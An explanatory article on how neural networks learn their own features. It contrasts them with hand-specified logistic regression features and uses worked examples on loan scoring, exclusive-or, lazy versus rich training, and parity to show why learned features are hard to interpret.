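# How machine learning builds its own features, how this differs from classical statistics, and why it makes models harder to interpret

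## Features, regression and what a reader can check

In machine learning, people write a program with adjustable numbers and let a procedure set those numbers from examples, instead of writing the rules themselves. Much of the field grew out of statistics, and a small regression and a large neural network both use arithmetic to turn input numbers into a prediction. In an ordinary regression, an analyst chooses and names the quantities the prediction is based on, such as income or age, but in a neural network most of these quantities form during training and nobody names them. This matters when someone has to inspect a model, because inspection usually starts by asking what its parts stand for.

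The *input*, written x, is the raw description of one case, such as the fields on a loan form or the colour of every pixel in a photograph. A *feature* is a quantity computed from the input that a model uses to make its prediction. It can be a field copied from the form or a value calculated from several fields, such as debt divided by income. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, describe how practitioners start with measurable variables, which they call raw features, and repeatedly transform them, by hand or automatically with an algorithm, into derived features that predict better.

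The *feature map*, written φ, is the function that turns x into the whole list of features, φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on. A *weight* is the number by which the model multiplies a feature before adding everything up. A model with fixed features is then

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where the dot is shorthand for w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …, one weight per feature. A person settles φ before any fitting happens, and fitting sets w and nothing else. A neural network has the form

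f(x) = w · φ(x; θ)

where θ stands for a further batch of numbers inside the feature map, which training adjusts as well. Any number that training sets is a *parameter*, so w and θ are both parameters. Changing w makes an existing feature count for more or less. Changing θ makes it a different feature. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give this formula in the chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* of their 2016 textbook, and they describe learning φ as the strategy of deep learning. The same line separates networks from kernel models, an older family that works by measuring how similar a new case is to the training cases. A kernel model, as *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) puts it, has a fixed set of features and learns only how to weight them.

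Inside a network, φ(x; θ) is a chain of small steps. A *neuron* is a weighted sum of its inputs passed through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. A *layer* is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and their activations become the inputs of the next layer. The layers before the final one are called hidden, and the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines a network's depth as the number of layers in the chain. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

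Models are usually trained by *gradient descent*. A loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers on the training examples. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process, often millions of times. Gradient descent can fit a regression too, but in a network the same steps also change the features.

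### Reading a small regression

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. Its analyst fits a logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to three columns of data. The American credit-scoring company FICO trains credit models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason, according to Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The numbers in the bank example are invented. Statisticians call a weight a "coefficient".

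| Column | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds ratio | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments, as % of income | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.06 |
| Missed payments, past two years | 0.70 | 0.15 | 2.01 | 1.50 to 2.70 |
| Years in current job | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.02 |

There is also an intercept, a constant of −3.00 that every applicant starts from. Take someone who spends 30% of income on debt, has missed two payments and has been in the same job for eight years. The score is

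z = −3.00 + 0.04 × 30 + 0.70 × 2 − 0.10 × 8 = −1.20

and the logistic function turns the score into a probability:

1 / (1 + e^1.20) ≈ 0.23

So the model estimates a 23% risk of default. Anyone with a calculator can repeat the arithmetic and see how much each feature changed the score. Debt added 1.2, the missed payments added 1.4, and the steady job subtracted 0.8.

Reading a coefficient requires the *odds*, the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. The score z is the logarithm of the odds, so the odds are e^z. One more missed payment adds 0.70 to z, so it multiplies the odds by e^0.70, or about 2. This factor, the *odds ratio*, is the same for every applicant because dividing the new odds by the old cancels every other term, as Christoph Molnar shows step by step in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression*.

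The change in probability varies between applicants. One more missed payment raises the risk from 23% to 38% for the person above, but from 2.7% to 5.2% for someone with debt payments at 10% of income, no missed payments and ten years in the job. Even people who build models for a living find these changes hard to predict. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at JP Morgan and analysed answers from 36 of them. Participants saw the coefficients of a logistic model with two columns, along with an input and the resulting output, and had to pick how far the output would move if one column changed. The most common answer was "Don't know", followed by wrong answers, and few were right. When the researchers replaced the logistic curve with a straight-line approximation, most answers were correct, and the success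 rate rose by somewhere between 23 and 50 percentage points. The participants did not know what kind of model it was, so the result probably overstates the trouble a prepared reader would have. Still, publishing the coefficients of even a tiny model does not guarantee that its users can predict its output.

The odds ratio of 2 also assumes that the other columns are *held fixed*. It compares two applicants with the same debt ratio and the same time in the job, one of whom has missed one more payment. It does not describe what happens to a person who starts missing payments, whose debts are probably growing at the same time. Adding a column can even change the sign of a coefficient. Stanford's *Logistic regression*, a set of course notes, uses a dataset on credit-card default in which students tend to carry higher balances, and people with higher balances default more. Among people with the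 *same* balance, students default less. Student status therefore has a positive coefficient when it is the only column in the regression, and a negative one when balance is added. Both coefficients are correct, but the first compares students with non-students overall, while the second compares those with the same balance. A reader can tell which comparison is being made from the column names.

The *standard error* estimates how much a coefficient would vary if the bank drew a fresh sample of the same size and fitted the model again. Going about two standard errors either side of the coefficient gives a 95% *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of samples, provided the form of the model is right. For missed payments the interval is 0.41 to 0.99, and exponentiating both ends gives odds ratios from 1.5 to 2.7. The odds-ratio interval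 for years in the job includes 1, so these data are consistent with job tenure making no difference. Intervals can be much wider, as in a worked example from University of New Mexico lecture notes, where the odds ratio is between 1.35 and 45.8. That range establishes the direction of the effect but leaves its size very uncertain.

A reader can also check the *residuals*, the differences between what happened and what the model predicted. A single residual is not much use when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether an applicant defaulted. So the analyst sorts applicants into bands by debt ratio and compares the average predicted risk in each band with the share who defaulted. If the model predicts too little risk at both ends and too much in the middle, the effect of debt is a curve and the analyst has fitted a straight line.

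### Why there is only one answer to read

All of this assumes that there is a single set of coefficients to interpret, as there is in the loan regression. Suppose two sets of coefficients, w and w′, gave every applicant the same score. Using their difference, w − w′, as the coefficients would then give every applicant a score of zero. If the columns are *linearly independent*, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others (counting the intercept as a column of ones), only coefficients that are all zero can do this, so w = w′. With independent columns, the loss is also shaped like a bowl with at most one lowest point, so any sound fitting procedure heads for the same place. Statisticians call parameters *identifiable* when the distribution of the data determines them uniquely.

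Coefficients can mislead when two columns hold the same information. If a model includes both "years in current job" and "months in current job", the months column is exactly twelve times the years column. A coefficient of −0.10 on years and 0 on months then gives the same predictions as +0.50 on years and −0.05 on months, as do infinitely many other pairs. A reader who saw only the +0.50 would conclude that long service raises the risk. Dropping one of the columns fixes this, and for the same reason Molnar gives a category with L possible values only L − 1 columns. A different problem occurs when a column perfectly separates the defaulters from everyone else. The best coefficient is then infinite, and the fit never converges unless the analyst penalises large weights.

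These failures have names, known causes and standard fixes. Lipton counts the guarantee of a unique solution, which deep networks lack, as an advantage of linear models because it gives the learning algorithm itself a kind of transparency.

### Adding a feature by hand

The three-column model adds the same amount to the score for each extra point of debt, for every applicant. If the residuals suggest that this is wrong, the analyst adds a column. To fit a curve, the new column might be the debt ratio squared. To fit an *interaction*, where the effect of one column depends on the value of another, it is usually a product, here missed payments times debt ratio. Suppose the new fit gives coefficients of 0.40 for missed payments and 0.01 for the product. One more missed payment then adds 0.40 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.70 to the score of someone with a debt ratio of 30%, the same as in the three-column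 model. At a debt ratio of 60% it adds 1.00, for an odds ratio of 2.7, and at 10% it adds 0.50, for an odds ratio of about 1.6.

The reader now has a small formula in place of a single number, but little else has changed. The model is still a weighted sum, because φ squares the debt ratio before the weights are applied. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that a regression with x² and x³ as extra columns is still linear regression. The proof of uniqueness still holds as long as the new column is not a weighted sum of the old ones. The new column also has a name and a definition, because somebody had to think of it and type it in.

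Relying on a person to think of each feature is also a weakness. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, says "we must somehow guess the right nonlinear features" before applying the linear model. Three columns give three pairwise products to consider, but 100 columns give 4,950 pairwise products and 161,700 three-way products, too many for an analyst to consider one at a time. Hanada's example of a colour picture, 100 pixels by 100, contains 30,000 numbers, which make about 450 million pairs and 4.5 trillion triples. Hardly any of those products would mean anything to a person. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh give this growth as one likely reason why practitioners seldom fit polynomials, the other being that polynomials take extreme values away from the centre of the data.

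For a long time, an analyst who knew the field would choose a few dozen good features and leave out the rest, so a person had considered every feature in the model. Slides from an introductory course at MIT describe this manual design of representations as having been the essence of machine learning. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) contrasts classical statistical models, which are small and have the structure that people give them, with large modern networks, which start out unorganised and acquire structure during training.

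### When the names stop helping

Regression can be hard to interpret too. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, argue that it deserves the same scrutiny as complex models. Their best point concerns correlated columns. "Holding the other columns fixed" makes sense when the columns vary separately. In medical and loan data they tend to move together, so the comparison may describe combinations of values that few real people have. Strong correlation also makes the coefficients unstable. When two columns are nearly duplicates, weight can shift between them from one sample to the next while the predictions barely change. Data preparation can also make coefficients harder to read, because after an analyst rescales every column to a common range, "one unit" no longer means a payment or a year.

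One of their complaints seems wrong, namely that a linear model cannot explain an individual decision because its coefficients are averages over everyone in the data. The breakdown for the loan applicant above, 1.2 from debt plus 1.4 from missed payments minus 0.8 for the job, is an exact account of how the model reached that score, though it may not be a good account of the applicant.

That depends heavily on the form of the model, and a wrong form is more misleading than a noisy coefficient. Salih and Wang give the example of hotel bookings in a European tourist city, which rise with the temperature until midsummer and then fall. A straight line fitted to such data can be almost flat, and a reader would conclude that temperature hardly matters. According to *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* (2020), cancellation between terms in a model with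 several variables can make both the size and the ranking of the coefficients arbitrary, so a list of the "most important" variables may mean very little. Confidence intervals don't reveal this problem, because they are calculated on the assumption that the model's form is correct. The residual check sometimes reveals a wrong form, so it is worth doing.

A regression can also be too large for a reader to follow. Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. The loan model is simulatable, but a regression with 5,000 columns is not, even though each step is still one multiplication and one addition. Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be more transparent than such a regression. He calls a model *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.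 Many regressions are not decomposable because their columns have no clear meaning. Even when the columns are meaningful, their coefficients can be easy to misread. Lipton notes that the coefficient linking vaccination to the risk of flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on projects in five fields to examine what happens when a model's features mean little to the people using them. In one project, social workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The score came from a linear regression, one of the simplest types of model, on more than 400 features that people had made by hand and described in English. The social workers were still confused, and most of the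 confusion and distrust came from the features. Some were clumsily worded, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others were clearly worded but affected the score in ways that made no sense to the people using it. One expert noticed that missing birth dates for both parents lowered the predicted risk considerably, and could not imagine why that would protect a child.

Zytek and colleagues conclude from cases like this that models are only as interpretable as their features, and they break "interpretable" into several properties. A *readable* feature uses words or codes that its audience knows. An *understandable* one refers to something in the world that people can reason about, and a *meaningful* one has a believable connection to the outcome. In a model that predicts a car's top speed, horsepower has all three properties. Horsepower rescaled for use in the model is readable and meaningful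 but no longer understandable. A column called x12, holding some engineered quantity, has none of them, even though it predicts well. The evidence is mostly one group of researchers' experience with their own collaborators, so it doesn't show how common such confusion is. But it does show that a feature can be unclear even when a person created it and gave it an English name.

Lipton draws the sharper conclusion that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. He argues that a linear model often needs heavily engineered columns to match a network's accuracy, whereas the network can start from raw or lightly processed data, which people can at least recognise. That difference is real, but Lipton is comparing a regression's *features* with a network's *inputs*. The regression's columns correspond to the hidden activations that the network's final weights act on, which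 are several layers away from recognisable inputs such as pixels.

The two kinds of model differ in whether their building blocks come with names, which only roughly matches how clear those building blocks are. Even a feature called x12 is computed by a line of code that an analyst wrote, and a puzzled reader can ask the analyst what it was for. A hidden neuron is also exactly defined, by weights that anyone with the model file can print out, but gradient descent set those weights to lower the loss, so there is no analyst to ask. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* warns that learned features may be useful for their task and still have no easily explained interpretation. Anyone who wants to name one has to study what the neuron does after training.

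## How training builds a new feature

The smallest standard problem that requires a model to have a new feature is *exclusive-or*. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and the right answer y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the inputs produces this. Weights of 1 and 1 get three of the four cases right, but they give 2 for the input (1, 1), where the answer is 0. The best straight-line fit by least squares predicts 0.5 for every input. The answer is 1 in half of the cases with x₁ = 0 and in half of the cases with x₁ = 1, so x₁ alone carries no information about y, and neither does x₂ alone.

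A statistician who notices this adds the product x₁x₂ as a third column, the same repair as the interaction in the loan model. The fit is then exact:

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

A network can manage without the extra column if it has two suitable hidden neurons. Write ReLU(z), short for "rectified linear unit", for the function that returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  and  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

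and let the output be h₁ − 2h₂.

| x₁, x₂ | Right answer | Straight line | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On these four inputs, h₂ is the same as the statistician's column, since it equals 1 only when both inputs are 1. The two models differ on other inputs. For example, at (½, ½) the formula with the product gives ½ and the network gives 1. The data contain no such input, so there is no way to tell from them which model is better.

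### One step with numbers

A person chose the weights of h₁ and h₂ above, but training has to reach similar weights from a random start, using only the gradient. Suppose the output is f = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …, where neuron j computes h_j = ReLU(w_j · x + b_j). The neuron's input weights are listed in w_j, b_j is a constant called the bias, and a_j is the output weight that multiplies the neuron's activation. The loss on one case is ½(f − y)².

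The chain rule gives the effect of w_j on the loss as a product of four factors. The loss changes with f at the rate f − y. The output f changes with h_j at the rate a_j. The activation h_j changes with its weighted sum at the rate 1 if the neuron is active, meaning that the sum is positive, and 0 if it is not. The weighted sum changes with w_j at the rate x. So

gradient for w_j = (f − y) · a_j · 1[neuron j active] · x

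where the bracket stands for 1 or 0. The gradient for the bias is the same without the x. Gradient descent multiplies these numbers by a small step size and subtracts them from the current weights.

Now suppose the first neuron already computes x₁ + x₂, with an output weight of 1. The second neuron is still half-formed. It computes ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5), and its output weight is −1. (These starting values are invented.)

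| x₁, x₂ | h₂ | f | y | f − y | Gradient for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 (inactive) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | (0.1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 0 (inactive) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The weight gradients add up to (−1.4, −1.5), and the bias gradient is −1.4. If we freeze the rest of the network to keep the arithmetic short, an update with a step size of 0.1 changes the second neuron to ReLU(0.74x₁ + 0.55x₂ − 0.36). The total loss falls from 1.13 to 0.66. Almost all of the gradient came from (1, 1), the only input the network got badly wrong.

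The step also made some predictions worse. The prediction for (1, 0) dropped from 0.9 to 0.62, because the neuron now responds too strongly there. These new errors enter the next gradients, and from the fourth step on they push the bias down. After several hundred steps the neuron settles at ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), still with an output weight of −1. Doubling everything inside a ReLU doubles its result, so the neuron contributes −2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to the output, the same as the second neuron of the hand-built solution.

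If the first step is repeated with the first neuron's output weight set to 0 and everything else the same, the errors on (1, 0) and (1, 1) become −1.1 and −0.5. The gradient for the second neuron's weights becomes (1.6, 0.5), so all of its weights go down instead of up. The second neuron can only subtract from the output, and because the first neuron now contributes nothing, subtracting no longer reduces the error. Further steps shrink the second neuron's activation towards zero on all four inputs.

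So whether the second neuron becomes a detector for "both inputs are on" or fades away depends on what the first neuron is doing. In a real run, all the neurons change at once, each adjusting to the others. The training program contains the examples, the loss, the step size and the random starting weights, but no description of a detector for two inputs being on. An inspector can therefore find out what h₂ computes but has no intended definition to check it against.

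### Features formed from the leftover error

The *residual* is the difference y − f between the correct answer y and the network's output f. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a network with one hidden layer, the neurons affect one another's training only through the residual, and uses this to describe training when all the weights start very close to zero. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning that its weights are too small to affect the output. A dormant neuron's weights turn towards whatever direction makes its activation correlate best with the residual, and they turn much faster than they grow. Eventually one neuron grows large enough to affect the output. The loss drops sharply, the active neurons readjust together, and the remaining dormant neurons train on the new residual. This process repeats, so the loss curve looks like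 a staircase, with a new feature at each drop.

The theory predicts the order and timing of the drops, and Kunin and colleagues found that its predictions matched experiments on several kinds of small network. In one experiment, networks learned modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) by building wave-shaped features, starting with the wave that contributes most to the answer. The theory is an approximation for two-layer networks with vanishingly small starting weights. Kunin and colleagues prove that it converges to the true training path in one simple class of network, but there is no general proof yet.

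Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, study exclusive-or in many dimensions. Each input consists of d random numbers, but only the first two affect the answer, which is +1 if they have opposite signs and −1 if they have the same sign. The loss is logistic, so the gradient of a hidden neuron has the form derived above, but with a different expression in place of f − y. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards (1, −1) or (−1, 1), the diagonals along which the signs differ, and those with negative output weights turn towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Early in training, the useful part of a neuron's weights grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.25η at each step, where η is the step size, while the part along the wrong diagonal hardly grows. This growth compounds, so the useful part comes to dominate, and the network eventually classifies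 nearly all points correctly except those close to the boundary. An earlier paper, *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), proved a similar result for inputs whose numbers each take only two values, using a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

These theorems predict the *population* of features very well, but not which neuron will take which role, because that depends on the random starting weights. In small networks even the population can vary. Exclusive-or has another two-neuron solution, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is the distance between the inputs. One neuron detects that the first input is larger, the other detects that the second is larger, and neither detects that both are on. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-neuron ReLU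 networks on exclusive-or from random starts and got six distinct solutions. These fell into two families that agree on the four exclusive-or inputs but differ on other inputs.

### Lazy and rich training

Gradient descent can also reduce the loss while barely changing the hidden features from their random starting state. Researchers call this the *lazy* regime, and call training that changes the features substantially the *rich* regime.

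To see how lazy training works, let θ₀ be the starting parameters and θ the current ones. If θ stays close to θ₀, a first-order approximation describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇θ f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇θ f(x; θ₀) lists the rates at which the output changes with each parameter at the start of training. Apart from the first term, which training does not change, the formula is the regression formula w · φ(x), where the feature map φ(x) is ∇θ f(x; θ₀) and the weights w are the changes in the parameters since the start. The network is now linear in its parameters, although it is still a curved function of x.

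In the worked example, the columns of this regression for hidden neuron j's input weights are a_j · 1[neuron j active] · x, which is the earlier gradient without the error. The column for its output weight is h_j. In the lazy regime, all of these columns keep their starting values. Each neuron therefore supplies copies of the inputs that switch on and off at a boundary set by the random initial weights, and training only sets how much each copy counts. These columns are fixed features, although nobody has named them either.

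The *neural tangent kernel* measures how similar two inputs are under this feature map:

K(x, x′) = ∇θ f(x; θ₀) · ∇θ f(x′; θ₀)

Training a lazy network with squared loss and small steps gives the same predictions as kernel regression with the kernel K. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the few cases in which theorists can solve a network's training exactly.

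A network can fit data while its weights barely move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced this effect to the scale of the network's output. If the output is multiplied by 30, the weights have to move only about a thirtieth as far to change a prediction by the same amount, and over so short a distance the neurons hardly change what they respond to. The same happens in very wide networks with conventional starting weights, because tiny changes to a huge number of weights add up to a large change in the output. But theorists found that even infinitely wide networks can learn features if the final layer is divided by the width, rather than by its square root as in the older convention.

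Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows the difference. A "teacher" network with three hidden neurons supplies the right answers for two-dimensional inputs. A "student" network with 200 hidden neurons trains on those answers, with its output multiplied by a constant α. Because the teacher has only three neurons, the experimenters know which three directions a good set of features would follow. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew a great deal and gathered around the teacher's directions. With α = 30, the weights barely moved and stayed scattered in their random starting directions. The loss went down in this case too, so the loss curve alone would not show whether the student's weights had gathered around the teacher's directions.

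The original experiment varied the size of the starting weights instead of α, using a student with 20 neurons. In a larger version with 100-dimensional inputs, 50 neurons and 1,000 training points, the error on new data rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation. The lazy students did worse on new data even though they had fitted their training data. Exclusive-or on four points would not reveal this weakness, since any four linearly independent columns can fit any four answers and there are no unseen cases to predict. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) gives an example close to exclusive-or, in which a network has to judge whether two items are the same or different. A neuron can detect a match by giving the two items opposite weights, so that identical items cancel. A lazy network cannot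 form such weights, so it has to rely on statistical differences between matching and non-matching pairs, which takes far more training data. Researchers have now proved that gaps of this kind exist for particular families of tasks.

Chizat and colleagues also forced two standard image classifiers into the lazy regime and tested them on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11 network got 89.7% of test images right with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Missing features probably explain only part of the gap. The lazy networks got only 61.0% and 55.0% of their own *training* images right, which suggests that the optimisation worked poorly, and two other methods with fixed features scored 82.3% and 84.2% on the test images. The experiment does show that ordinary training of these networks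 was far from lazy.

Lazy training still matters in practice. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training a finished model a little further on new data) stays close to the linear approximation. If so, fine-tuning would mostly reweight features the model already has.

### A partial law for the first layer

In the rich regime it would be useful to predict which features will form. The best-known attempt comes from Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, a paper that *Science* published in 2024. It connects two matrices. One comes from the first layer's weights. If W₁ has a row of input weights for each neuron, then W₁ᵀW₁ records how strongly the layer as a whole amplifies each direction of the input. Its i-th diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights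 on input i. The other matrix, the *average gradient outer product*, ignores the weights and looks at the network's behaviour. For each training example, take the rates at which the output changes with each input, ∇ₓf, multiply every pair of these rates together to fill a square table, and average the tables over the examples. The i-th diagonal entry is the average squared sensitivity of the output to input i. The proposed law is

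W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ (average of ∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ)ˢ

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and s is a positive power, which the original paper set to 1 and later work often sets to ½. In words, the first layer amplifies an input direction to the extent that the output depends on it. The paper proposes the same relation for deeper layers, with the layer's own inputs in place of x.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found first-layer correlations of 0.970 to 0.998 between the two matrices on four tasks using photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie. Across 121 smaller tasks with tabular data, the median correlations in networks with five hidden layers were above 0.85. In the tabular experiments, they started the first layer's weights near zero so that random starting values would not distort the comparison.

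The matrices can also reveal unintended features. One network trained to detect lipstick was right on 90.79% of test photographs, but both matrices showed that it relied on pixels around the eyes. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. When they replaced the eyes, it fell by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. Presumably people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too. Gradient descent reinforces the use of any pixels that reduce the error, whether or not they show the lips.

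In another test, the same researchers added a small star to the corner of pictures of planes and trucks, and the star's colour indicated which of the two the picture showed. When the network had fitted nearly all of its training pictures, it was not yet using the star and classified about 80% of the test pictures correctly. As training continued, the first layer came to amplify the star's pixels, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. A network's features can therefore keep changing after it already performs well on the training data.

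The relation is approximate. Simon and colleagues call it "heuristic and inexact", but note that it often predicts well which directions the first layer amplifies most. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that the match is usually high but not perfect, and that it depends on the starting weights, the architecture, the data and the training procedure. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that the right power changes with depth. It is 1/L in networks of L layers without nonlinear functions, given suitable starting weights.

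They also found a small counterexample. Suppose the correct output is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. A network with one neuron for each term computes this exactly, and its W₁ᵀW₁ has zeros off the diagonal because no neuron uses both inputs. The gradient table has nonzero values there because the output is sensitive to both inputs when both are positive. No power s can make the two proportional. Adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero makes the relation hold exactly, although this neuron has no effect on any prediction.

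In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) built a dataset on which the relation nearly disappears. The similarity between the two matrices was below 0.068, where 1 is a perfect match. They derived a replacement from the fact that the gradient is zero once training has converged. It requires a penalty on large weights during training, and its similarity on the same dataset was 0.994. But the replacement holds only at the end of training and matches the weights poorly for most of the process, so it describes finished features better than it describes how they form.

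Even where the relation is exact, it leaves out a lot about the network. In the exclusive-or network, both neurons have the input weights (1, 1), and the output changes only along that direction, so the two matrices match perfectly. They show that the network's output depends on the sum of its inputs, but not that one neuron starts to respond at 0 and the other at 1. Without that difference, the network could not solve the problem.

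### What counts as learning a feature

Researchers still disagree about what "feature learning" means. According to Simon and colleagues, everyone agrees that it requires, at a minimum, that the hidden activations for a given input change from their values at the start of training. Lazy networks do not meet this condition in the limit. The condition is precise and easy to measure but weak, because random drift in the weights would satisfy it.

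Changing the features does not always improve them, either. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* analyzes a single gradient step in networks without nonlinear functions. The step adds to every hidden layer a component aligned with the right answers, five times as strong in the second layer as in the first and fourteen times as strong in the third. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no setting of the new features beats a well-tuned regression on the old ones. The new features can do better if the inputs have a dominant direction that is also relevant to the answer and the noise is low enough.

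In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) object that "rich" lumps together many kinds of change, some of them harmful, as when a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They propose measuring the result instead. In a given layer, pictures of cats produce one cloud of activations and pictures of dogs produce another. Their measure is based on how few dimensions are enough to separate such clouds with flat boundaries, and it improves as the clouds become less tangled. In their experiments, it tracked the degree of rich learning better than conventional measures such as the change in the weights. They deliberately designed it to work without identifying the features.

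People who inspect networks often use "feature" to mean something a person could recognise. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition connecting this usage with the lazy and rich regimes among the open problems. In the exclusive-or network, h₂ fits the different definitions of a feature because it changes during training, affects the output and has an obvious description. In a larger network, a neuron may fit some definitions but not others. It may change a great deal and end up with an output weight near zero, or it may affect thousands of predictions without matching any concept that people have a word for.

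## How later layers build features from earlier ones

The hidden neurons in the exclusive-or network work directly on the inputs. In a deeper network, later neurons work on features that earlier layers have built, so they can compute much more complicated features even though each neuron is just as simple.

*Parity* is a standard example. The parity of a list of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise, so exclusive-or is the parity of two bits. Suppose an analyst wants a regression that gives the parity of eight bits, using products of the bits as extra columns. The exact formula is

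y = Σxᵢ − 2Σxᵢxⱼ + 4Σxᵢxⱼxₖ − … − 128x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

where the sums run over every single bit, every pair, every triple and so on. That makes 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 + 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 255 columns. Every one of them has a nonzero coefficient, and because the columns are linearly independent, no other coefficients fit exactly.

A network can instead apply exclusive-or repeatedly. It combines the bits in four pairs, then the four results in two pairs, then the last two results.

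| Stage | Values for one example |
|---|---|
| Input bits | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| After four exclusive-ors | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| After two more | 1, 1 |
| After the last one | 0 |

Each exclusive-or takes two hidden neurons, so the seven need 14, in layers of eight, four and two. The network can be this small because it works out the parity of the first two bits once and later layers build on the result. With 64 bits, the tree needs 126 neurons and the regression needs about 18 billion billion columns.

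The parity of the first two bits is h₁ − 2h₂. The next layer's weights do this subtraction, so no single neuron in this tree holds the parity. Someone who examined the neurons one at a time would find "at least one bit is on" and "both bits are on", but would have to combine them to find the feature the next layer uses.

The figure of 255 depends on how the analyst writes the bits. If 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1, each bit that is on flips the sign of the product of all eight. The regression then needs one column:

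y = ½ − ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

An analyst who thinks of this column has solved the problem before fitting anything. A network with a single hidden layer of eight neurons can also compute parity. If s is the number of bits that are on, the neurons can compute ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 1) and so on up to ReLU(s − 7). Output weights of 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2 and −2 turn these into a zigzag that is 0 at every even s and 1 at every odd s. So the tree shows how repeated construction can save work, but it doesn't prove that depth is necessary.

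### When training can find the steps

It also doesn't show that training would produce the tree. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) stresses that even when a network can approximate a function, gradient-based training may not find the right weights efficiently. Parity is a notoriously hard case. If the bits are random, knowing the parity of the first two doesn't help predict the parity of all eight, because the other six are equally likely to preserve it or flip it. A neuron that began to compute this intermediate step would therefore not reduce the error, so gradient descent would not tend to strengthen it.

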